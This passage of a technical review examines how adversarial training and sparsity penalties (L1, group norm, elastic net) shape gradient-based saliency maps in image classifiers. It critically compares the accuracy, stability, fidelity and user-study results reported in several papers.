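In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. There are two classes, and training minimizes

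$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon\,V_\varepsilon(f) \;+\; \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big(a_j^2+\|w_j\|_2^2\big).$$

The term $V_\varepsilon(f)$ measures how far a permitted perturbation can push the network's score towards the wrong class, divided by $\varepsilon$ and averaged over the training examples. The last term is weight decay, a squared L2 penalty on the weights $w_j$ into each hidden unit and the weight $a_j$ out of it.

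The theorem describes what happens when the number of training examples and the number of hidden units grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. If they shrink slowly enough and their ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaches a positive number $\alpha$, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit minimizes

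$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The integral is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data, and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty among two-layer networks of any width that represent $f$. When the data allow many equally good classifiers, training therefore selects one with a small average L1 norm and low complexity $[f]_{\mathcal B}$.

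The proof assumes that the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the score, and that classifiers with a large constant output do clearly worse than the best one. It also assumes that some function with finite $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ reaches the lowest possible loss, that each class has a continuous density, and that the data have positive density everywhere in the region considered. Photographs don't satisfy this last condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise.

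In a two-dimensional example of this tie-breaking, Lunk and colleagues made the labels completely random inside a central square, so any boundary between the classes is equally accurate there. Training with L-infinity perturbations gave a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry, whereas L2 perturbations gave a roughly diagonal one.

However, the L1 norm alone doesn't explain the axis-parallel stretches. The boundary has to cross the square, whose sides have length 1, from one corner to the opposite one. A straight diagonal has length 1.41, and for a score that rises from 0 to 1 across the boundary, each unit of length adds 1.41 to the L1 penalty, for a total of 2. A boundary that follows one side and then the other has length 2 and adds 1 per unit, so its total is also 2. Under an L2 penalty, the totals are 1.41 for the diagonal and 2 for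 the boundary along the sides, so the diagonal has the lower penalty. Since the L1 penalty is the same for both, something else must have led to the sparse solution, which is the boundary along the sides.

### What the theorem leaves open

Lunk and colleagues list several limitations. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, more than two classes or units other than ReLU, although they expect it to extend to some of these cases. It also requires weight decay to be about as strong as the adversarial term. The objective is the same as ordinary adversarial training only for special losses, which don't include the cross-entropy used in the experiments.

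The theorem also concerns solutions at or very near the minimum of the objective, which gradient descent may not reach. It describes the limit as the budget goes to zero, while the sparsest maps in the experiments came from larger budgets. Real datasets may also be too small to come near this limit. For example, if $\varepsilon = n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ training examples, which the theorem permits, the proof requires $\log^{3/2}(n)/n^{1/6}$ to be small. This quantity is about 6 for 50,000 images and falls below 1 only with tens of trillions.

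Even in the limit, a small average L1 norm doesn't guarantee sparse maps, because a network can also lower the norm by shrinking its gradients. Experiments have to test whether the pattern changes as well.

### Experiments with deep networks

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of L-infinity budgets, using five random seeds for each, and also examined pretrained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more values below fixed thresholds. Hoyer sparsity also rose, so the gradients didn't just shrink.

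On CIFAR-10, training with L2 perturbations did not raise Hoyer sparsity, and stronger weight decay barely changed it. So the concentration seems to come from the L-infinity limit, not from robust training or small weights in general.

The closest test of the theorem used two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective the theorem analyses.

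These numbers may also explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the two norms fall together. For a map with 3,072 values, Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.12 to 0.20 when the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm falls by only 9%, from 48.9 to 44.5. A change that small is easy to overlook in a plot of one norm against the other.

"Sparse" is a relative term. A map of random numbers from a normal distribution also has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.2. In the ImageNet networks, very few gradient values were exactly zero after adversarial training, though most were extremely close to it.

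### Lower accuracy

In the experiments of Lunk and colleagues, even small budgets made the gradients sparser, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of ordinary training. Larger budgets lowered this accuracy.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives an idea of how large the loss can become. The experiments used L-infinity budgets of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table covers plain gradient maps. ROS measures instability, so lower is better, and "smoothed" refers to a modified network the paper proposes as a remedy.

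| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
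| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose by 0.19 and accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points. Chalasani and colleagues had raised the index by 0.081 and lost about half a point of accuracy, using a perturbation budget roughly 25 times smaller and a different attribution method. On ImageNette, the index rose by only 0.02 and accuracy fell by 25.5 points. The budget there was tiny, so the training setup may be partly responsible. The network also wasn't very robust, classifying only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

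The maps were about as faithful as before. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and measured how much the output fell. For plain gradients, the result improved from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and worsened from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST. These figures compare different networks, which may not be equally sensitive to missing pixels.

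### Output-side stability

ROS stands for relative output stability, despite being higher for less stable maps. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced it because a good explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour changes. They therefore compare the change in the map with the change in the output:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\|(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\; c\big)}.$$

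Here $\phi(x)$ is the saliency map, $z(x)$ contains the class scores, and $x'$ runs over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted class. The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, so it gives relative changes. The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero.

ROS was higher after adversarial training on all three datasets, for both plain and integrated gradients. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps can change noticeably even when the outputs hardly change. But in another test, they added random noise to the images without changing the predictions, and the maps of adversarially trained networks kept their structure better than those of ordinary networks.

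Part of the conflict may come from how ROS works. If each score in the map (4, 2, 1, 0.5) changes by 0.1, the L2 norm of the relative changes is 0.23. For the more focused map (4, 2, 0.01, 0.005), the same changes give 22.4, almost entirely because of two pixels too faint to notice. A sparser map therefore gets a worse ROS unless the fluctuations of its faint pixels shrink along with their scores.

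The denominator creates a similar problem. Halving all the class scores halves the change in the output but does not affect the relative changes in a gradient map, so ROS doubles. Since adversarial training makes class scores less sensitive to the input, ROS could rise even if the maps were just as steady. The measured trade-off between sparsity and stability may therefore be partly an artefact.

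### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues tried to restore stability by smoothing the network's internal activations. They motivate this with a bound for single-layer models $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$:

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sup_s|H''(s)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2.$$

A function with less curvature has steadier gradients. But in this model the gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the map can change in size and sign, but the relative strength of its pixels stays the same. The bound therefore can't explain why the pattern of a deep network's map would shift.

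The smoothing block sits after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original activations. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual.

The block kept nearly all of the gain in the Gini index. For plain gradients, it reversed about two thirds of the rise in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The maps also became more similar under random noise. On ImageNette, the smoothed network lost another 4.2 points of accuracy.

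The choice of filter had unpredictable effects. A median filter lowered the ROS of plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST to 10.01, better than with ordinary training, but raised that of integrated gradients from 9.19 to 11.94. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian smoothing, Bhusal and colleagues report an ROS of 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a gap nearly as large as the total rise of 0.23 caused by adversarial training.

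### What people made of the maps

Gomez and colleagues left the question of whether focused maps are easier to understand to a user experiment. Bhusal and colleagues ran one with 65 graduate students who had at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maps came from all three kinds of network and appeared in random order, and the students did not know which network had produced each one. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

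| Training | Explanation is sufficient | I trust the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The percentages come from a final task in which the students compared the three maps side by side. They often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing improved comprehensibility and sufficiency but added little to trust.

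The students clearly preferred the more focused maps, though even the best ratings were only slightly above the middle of the scale. The study didn't test whether the maps helped them predict what a network would do or notice its mistakes. The trust ratings are a reason to be careful, because the students trusted the ordinary networks least, even though those networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on clean images than the other two.

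## L1, group and elastic net penalties compared on one task

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia trained the same image classifier with L1, group and elastic net penalties on its input gradients. L1 gave the sparsest maps, and the elastic net gave the most stable ones. They proposed this training to replace methods that sparsify a map afterwards, and argued that it doesn't reduce fidelity. The claim holds for how they compute the map, but the training changes the network that the map explains.

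### Sparsifying a finished map

An attacker can slightly alter an image so that its class stays the same but its gradient map changes completely. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, looked for a map that resists such attacks. They started from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Their version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, first sets the largest values in each copy's map, say the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which its value is 1.

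Each copy therefore has an L0 budget, but the averaged map doesn't. If the copies agree, a tenth of the pixels score 1 and the others 0. If they disagree completely, every pixel scores about 0.1.

Thresholding creates the large gaps between scores that a guarantee needs. Let $s_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th largest score, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\rho$ the L2 norm of the attack, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ if

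$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_{(i)}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge s_{(2K-i)}.$$

For example, if an attack is a fifth the size of the noise, a pixel that scored 0.5 will still outrank every pixel that scored 0.34 or less. The formula ignores sampling error, and Levine and colleagues needed 8,192 noisy copies per image to make that error small enough. Thresholding turned a practically empty guarantee into a useful but narrow one. Their main example covers attacks with an L2 norm of 0.03, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by about 8 steps out of 255.

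### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, build the sparsity into an optimization problem. For an image $x$, their method looks for a nearby image $\tilde x$ with a lower class score:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; f_c(\tilde x) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 + \eta\,\|\tilde x - x\|_1.$$

Here $\rho$ controls how far the image may move. The saliency map is the change $\tilde x - x$ divided by $\rho$. Without the L1 term, this equals the negative gradient at $\tilde x$, so the method explains a neighbour of the image instead of the image itself. The L1 term leaves a pixel unchanged unless changing it lowers the score enough. Together, the L1 term and the existing squared L2 term form an elastic net penalty.

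In a linear model, the L1 version is soft thresholding. A group version replaces the L1 norm with the sum of the L2 norms of several patches. Suppose the weights are (4, 2, 1, 0.5), the first two pixels form one patch and the last two form another. With $\eta = 1.2$, the sizes of the scores are about (2.93, 1.46, 0, 0). The group penalty removes the whole second patch and keeps the first pixel's score at twice the second's, a ratio that L1 would distort.

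Zhang and Farnia proved a limit on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly, provided the class score doesn't curve downwards too sharply. The limit is the same with and without the L1 or group term, so it comes from the smoothing, not the sparsity.

They used the sparse version to examine a network's mistakes. The network had labelled a gas pump as a tricycle, and the map highlighted a person between two wheels. In a photograph of a church that the network labelled as a restaurant, the map highlighted people sitting on benches.

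They also found that the L2 distance between their maps and the plain gradient grew as they increased the smoothing, reaching values similar to SmoothGrad's. For integrated gradients, the distance was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet. Zhang and Farnia suggested that this distance could be linked to the maps' better appearance and robustness. A year later, Farnia and two other colleagues treated it as a loss of fidelity.

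### What the sparsity cost

Gong and colleagues opened with an example in which sparsifying a gradient map cost more than 82% of its fidelity score. The score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which they took from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). It comes from a version of the deletion test and averages the drops in the model's output over all the steps:

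$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f_c(x^{(0)}) - f_c(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. A higher value is better. Gong and colleagues divided the result by the AOPC of the plain gradient map. In their example, following the sparse map therefore lowered the output by less than 18% as much, on average, as following the original map did.

The example is extreme. The supplement to the paper gives average losses, which are much smaller:

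| Sparse map | Compared with | Loss after 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsified gradient | Plain gradient | 2.75% | 18.93% | 36.16% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | 25.34% | 24.84% | 18.13% |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | SmoothGrad | 11.29% | 32.32% | 45.61% |

Ties among the pixels set to zero probably explain much of the first row. Thresholding a gradient keeps the order of the highest scores, so the first steps remove nearly the same pixels as they would without it. Once the non-zero pixels run out, the remaining pixels are removed in arbitrary order, and the loss grows. Sparsified SmoothGrad also discards the sizes of the top values, which may be why it loses a quarter of the score within the first 20 steps. The last row is harder to interpret because it compares Sparse MoreauGrad with SmoothGrad rather than with MoreauGrad without the L1 term,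 so it mixes the loss from sparsity with the difference between two kinds of smoothing.

### Three penalties on one gradient

The alternative is to train the network until its plain gradient is sparse. Gong and colleagues did this with adversarial training, in which the norm that limits the perturbation determines the norm that training penalizes. Besides L1, they derived two other penalties for a gradient $g$. The group norm divides the image into patches $S_1, \dots, S_t$ and adds up their L2 norms. The elastic net adds a squared L2 term to L1:

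$$\|g\|_{2,1} = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\|g_{S_j}\|_2, \qquad \varepsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \varepsilon_2\|g\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty comes from an attack that may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The group norm comes from an attack that may change every patch, as long as the L2 norm of the change within each patch stays below $\varepsilon$. The elastic net comes from an attack that may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon_1$ without penalty, and any larger change incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

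The next table shows which maps get lower values under each of the three penalties. Each map has two patches of two pixels, and all the weights are 1.

| Map (patches separated by a bar) | L1 | Group norm | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 \| 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2, 0 \| 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2, 2 \| 0, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 12 |
| 1, 1 \| 1, 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 8 |

The L1 norm is the same for all four maps. The group norm is lower when the scores within a patch are even, but it doesn't distinguish between one even patch and two. As with L1, the classification loss has to determine which patches are kept. The elastic net penalty is lowest for the uniform map, so its squared term works against sparsity. But that term also settles cases that L1 leaves open, such as how to divide the weight between two similar pixels. Under L1, a small change in the training data can change the split. The squared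 term favours an even split, which should make the maps more stable.

Ordinary adversarial training may already include a similar penalty. Lunk and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, the regularizer in their theorem becomes the L1 norm of the weights plus a multiple of the weights' unsquared L2 norm. The L2 term comes from weight decay. Gong and colleagues also used weight decay, so their L1 networks weren't trained with an L1 penalty alone.

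### Results on ImageNette

They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, on the 9,469 training photographs of ImageNette and tested it on 3,925 others. Each training step used a single-step attack. The table gives the strengths in standard deviations of the pixel values.

| Penalty | Strength | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.465 | 89.0% | 1.81 |
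| L1 | 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.5% | 2.95 |
| L1 | 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.1% | 2.12 |
| L1 | 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.9% | 1.97 |
| Group norm | 0.10 | 0.501 | 86.8% | 2.57 |
| Group norm | 0.50 | 0.492 | 87.6% | 1.32 |
| Group norm | 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.8% | 0.40 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.571 | 87.7% | 2.60 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.574 | 87.7% | 3.24 |
| Elastic net | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.544 | 87.2% | 3.14 |
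| Elastic net | 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.601 | 84.6% | 2.31 |
| Elastic net | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.618 | 84.7% | 2.11 |
| Elastic net | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.603 | 84.5% | 2.17 |

Gong and colleagues describe the losses in accuracy as zero or minor, which is true only of the weaker penalties. With L1, accuracy did not fall when the Gini index first rose by 0.10, but it fell by 11.6 percentage points over the next 0.09. The small gain in accuracy at the weakest L1 setting could be chance, since an accuracy of 89% on 3,925 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

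These results also suggest that the penalty itself didn't cause the heavy loss of accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues saw on the same dataset. The middle L1 setting here lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points, although it allows perturbations roughly three times as large as theirs if the standard deviation of the pixels is about a quarter of the pixel range.

The Gini index treats every pixel separately, which puts the group norm at a disadvantage. The group norm is meant to produce the map (2, 2, 0, 0), which has an index of 0.5, while (4, 0, 0, 0) has 0.75. A measure of how connected the high-scoring pixels are would have been a fairer test, but Gong and colleagues judged connectedness by eye.

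The L1 and elastic net results are close, and the squared term may have had little effect at these strengths. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if its gradient has an L2 norm of 1, a typical entry is about 0.0026. With both strengths at 0.01, the squared term adds about 0.00005 to a perturbation of 0.01. Its effect is larger for the few largest entries and for higher values of $\varepsilon_2$. The three elastic nets with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ have accuracies within 0.6 points of the L1 network of the same strength, and Gini indices within 0.02.

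### DiffROAR

The last column of the table measures whether the highest-scoring pixels are the useful ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, introduced DiffROAR for this purpose. It makes two copies of the dataset, one that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom $k$%. A new network learns from each copy, and the score is the difference between their accuracies:

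$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

Random maps score 0 on average. A negative score means pixels with low attributions were more useful than those with high ones. In deletion tests, the model's output may fall merely because it was never trained on images with holes in them. Retraining avoids this problem.

Gong and colleagues averaged the score over nine values of $k$, from 10 to 90%, with three retrained networks for each. The elastic net's best score was 3.24, meaning the top pixels gave an accuracy only 3.24 percentage points higher than the bottom ones. It beat the best L1 result by 0.29 points. Without error bars, it is hard to say whether that difference is real, but the gap to standard training is larger.

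More sparsity did not improve the DiffROAR score, which fell as the L1 penalty got stronger and was lower with the strongest group penalty than with no penalty. Shah and colleagues found the opposite, as their scores rose with the perturbation budget on all four datasets. Differences in retraining may explain part of the disagreement. Shah and colleagues retrained the same type of network that produced the maps, while Gong and colleagues made the maps with EfficientNet-B0 and retrained a ResNet-34, which may rely on different pixels.

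The average can also hide problems at particular values of $k$. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, ordinary networks had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes when $k$ was below 40%. These low values matter most for the small, focused maps that a sparsity penalty is supposed to produce.

### Stability and attacks on the map

To test stability, Gong and colleagues trained each kind of network twice, changing the random seed and about a tenth of the training photographs. They compared the two networks' maps for 500 test images. Adversarial training made the maps much more alike, and the elastic net's maps were the most alike, as one would expect from its squared term.

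Structural similarity, one of the two measures, was misleading for very sparse maps. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures, so Sparsified SmoothGrad scored well because two mostly black pictures look alike. The overlap between the highest-scoring pixels showed that the maps highlighted different places.

The networks also resisted attacks on their maps better than ordinary networks did, with or without SmoothGrad, and the elastic net and group norm did slightly better than L1. Levine and colleagues, who designed the attack, had found almost no benefit from adversarial training on handwritten digits. In their test, 58.5% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there after the attack for an adversarially trained network, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary one. They trained with L2 perturbations, which don't penalize the L1 norm. That may explain the different result,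 but they also used a different dataset and network.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph a map should highlight, so Gong and colleagues also used artificial images from *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Each image has a background, an object, and a small region on the object that determines the image's class. Under the strict score, a map must separate all three, with high values on the small region and middling values on the rest of the object. The simpler score treats everything outside the small region as background.

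| Training | Recall, object and features | Precision, object and features | Recall, features only | Precision, features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9% | 32.6% | 44.5% | 16.2% |
| L1 | 6.4% | 29.2% | 65.1% | 30.8% |
| Group norm | 7.5% | 27.4% | 63.8% | 29.8% |
| Elastic net | 8.4% | 26.8% | 65.7% | 31.3% |

Recall is the share of relevant pixels that the map highlighted, and precision is the share of highlighted pixels that were relevant. All three penalties raised recall of the distinguishing features by about 20 points but lowered recall of the informative regions as a whole. The ordinary network's map was brighter on the body of the object than on the part that determines the class. L1 reduced recall of the object the most, which fits its stronger push towards sparsity.

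However, the known answers describe the images, not the networks. A network can sometimes recognize a class from an object's general shape, and a faithful map would then highlight that shape. The test can't show whether recall rose because the maps got better or because the networks came to rely on the distinguishing features.

### A penalty added directly to the loss

To a first approximation, adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the gradient. Gong and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained with the penalty written directly into the loss failed to produce structured maps, much as Ross had found that L1 made gradients no sparser than L2 on photographs. Gong and colleagues attributed the failure to the difficulty of optimizing such a loss. Another possible reason is that a direct penalty acts only on the gradient at each training image, so the gradient can still be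 large nearby, while an attack of finite size also tests nearby points. The evidence is a few example maps, with no Gini index for the directly penalized networks.

Adding random noise to the training images made the maps somewhat cleaner, but they still looked much worse than those from adversarial training. Using several attack steps instead of one made the L1 maps less sparse and the elastic net maps sparser. Gong and colleagues think the elastic net benefits because its perturbation penalty is smooth, which makes the attack easier to optimize.

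The same approach can direct a map towards chosen pixels. Gong and colleagues used records of where experts had looked in photographs of 200 bird species, and penalized the squared gradient more strongly outside those regions. In the most important regions, they reversed the perturbation, which rewards a large gradient. The overlap between the top 5% of the map and the experts' gaze rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted L2 penalty never raised the overlap above 34.2%.

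### The same map of a different network

Gong and colleagues write that their sparsity does not "cost any loss in fidelity to the simple-gradient map", because they leave the definition of the map unchanged. That is correct, but it follows from their fidelity score, which compares a map with the simple gradient of the same network. Their map is the simple gradient, so it gets a perfect score for any network, even one whose gradients have nothing to do with its decisions.

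In their sanity checks, the maps changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. A network trained on random labels gave the same prediction for every image, and its map was blank. A map that didn't depend on the network would have failed these checks. But a network whose output doesn't depend on its input has a zero gradient however it was trained, so the blank map doesn't show how faithful the other maps are.

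A better test compares how well each map explains its own network. In Bhusal and colleagues' pixel-removal test on ImageNette, plain gradients scored 0.13 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and integrated gradients scored 0.33 for the ordinary network and 0.40 for the adversarially trained one. So the sparser maps were at least as faithful to the adversarially trained network as the ordinary network's maps were to the ordinary network.

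Shah and colleagues found a case in which an adversarially trained network's map was clearly more faithful than an ordinary network's. They built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a meaningless pattern, in random order. Both kinds of network classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. The ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that an ordinary network's gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. Fidelity to the plain gradient is therefore a doubtful standard for an ordinary network, and a method that departs from it may be correcting an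 error.

None of this helps someone who has to explain a network that is already in use. On ImageNette, the ordinary network and the one trained with the strongest L1 penalty differ by 10.2 points in accuracy, so their predictions must differ on at least 400 of the 3,925 test images. On those images, the sparse map explains a prediction that the ordinary network never made. Even where the predictions match, the two networks may have reached them differently, and only a map of the ordinary network can show how it reached its own.

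## What a small explanation leaves out

A saliency map can highlight only pixels that matter and still omit much of the evidence the model uses. A sparsity penalty encourages such omissions whenever part of the evidence is enough to produce the output. The usual tests often miss these omissions because they check only whether the highlighted pixels matter, not whether others do too.

### Two features, either of which is enough

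Suppose a network recognizes a bicycle by its front wheel or its rear wheel, and either wheel alone gives the full class score. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the mask values of the two wheels, the score could be

$$f(m) = m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2,$$

which is 1 if at least one wheel is fully visible and 0 if both are gone.

The preservation objective is $\lambda(m_1 + m_2) - f(m)$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it is lowest when the mask keeps exactly one wheel, since keeping the second would add $\lambda$ to the penalty and nothing to the score. The objective doesn't determine which wheel the mask keeps, so two runs may give different explanations.

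The deletion objective is $\lambda(1 - m_1) + \lambda(1 - m_2) + f(m)$. Deleting one wheel leaves the score at 1, so the mask has to delete both to lower the score. Deleting both lowers the objective only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the preservation mask shows one wheel and the deletion mask shows none.

Gradient descent may fail to find the deletion mask even when the sparsity penalty has a low weight. While one wheel is fully visible, fading the other doesn't change the score, so an optimizer that starts from the intact image gets no gradient toward deleting either one. Fong and Vedaldi's masks started from a blurred disc that already removed most of the score, which helps avoid this problem.

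Now suppose the two scores have to add up to 1. As with any fixed total, an L2 penalty then splits the credit evenly. Shapley values do the same, because whichever wheel comes first gets all the credit. The even split shows both wheels, but several other networks would produce it too:

| What gives the full score | Smallest set that keeps it | Smallest set whose removal brings it to zero | Shapley values |
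|---|---|---|---|
| Either wheel | One wheel | Both wheels | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both wheels together, with no score for one | Both wheels | One wheel | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both wheels, with half the score for each | Both wheels | Both wheels | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The front wheel only | Front wheel | Front wheel | 1, 0 |

If the total credit were the only constraint, an L2 penalty would split it equally, even in the last row, where the rear wheel doesn't affect the network's output.

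The preserving and deleting sets distinguish all four networks only when used together. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) uses a similar two-sided check, measuring prediction accuracy with the selected features and then with the omitted ones. If the network still predicts the right class from the omitted wheel, the explanation is incomplete. People may not notice the omission. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study preferred sharper maps, but a map can show one wheel sharply and still omit the other.

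### Evidence for the wrong label

A small mask can also highlight evidence that hardly counts in the full image. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) used two terms from logic to describe this. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here the statement is that the network gives image $x$ the label $a$. The network's probability $f(x, a)$ measures how true the statement is, and the saliency map for that label serves as the proof. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the sum property, which is often called completeness too.

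To judge a map, Gupta and colleagues keep its top pixels, turn the others grey and record the probability of label $a$. They call the average over all possible numbers of kept pixels $g$. Leaving aside two small thresholds for probabilities near zero, the scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\Big(\frac{g}{f(x,a)},\, 1\Big), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\Big(\frac{f(x,a)}{g},\, 1\Big).$$

Completeness is low if the map fails to recover a probability that the network assigned. Soundness is low if the map produces a probability much higher than the one the network assigned. For each measure, an image's score is its worst score over all labels, and these scores are then averaged over images.

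In one example, a network gave a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak total variation penalty, the masks for these labels reached average probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29, so completeness was perfect but soundness was 0.44. With a penalty ten times as strong, the averages were 0.65 and 0.15, so completeness fell to 0.97 and soundness rose to 0.89.

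Some cases were far worse. A network gave a picture of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 for "frog", but a mask optimized for that label raised the probability to an average of 0.71. That mask also had a total variation penalty, so smoothness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The main experiment used 1,000 images from ImageNette and a ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues optimized their own masks with L1 and total variation penalties on a coarse grid, and filled the removed areas with pixels from another photograph. Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

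| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their masks, default settings | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Total variation weight cut to a tenth | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Full-resolution mask instead of a coarse grid | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Grey filling instead of another photograph | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| iGOS++ | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
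| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The stronger total variation penalty raised soundness by 0.19 and lowered completeness by 0.03. Choosing settings by the insertion score would have led to the weaker penalty, whose masks support wrong labels more easily.

But a high soundness score means little by itself. Random saliency values score higher on soundness than the 2017 masks, because a map that supports no label well also doesn't support a wrong one. An earlier masking network matched the best soundness score, 0.84, by returning the same map for every label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall.

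They also use a linear classifier to explain why smoothness helps. Suppose six inputs contribute 3, −1, 2, −2, 3 and −1 to the score, for a total of 4, and a positive total means class A. A mask that can pick any two inputs can choose −1 and −2, which sum to −3 and support class B. If the two must be neighbours, the possible sums are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and none of them supports class B.

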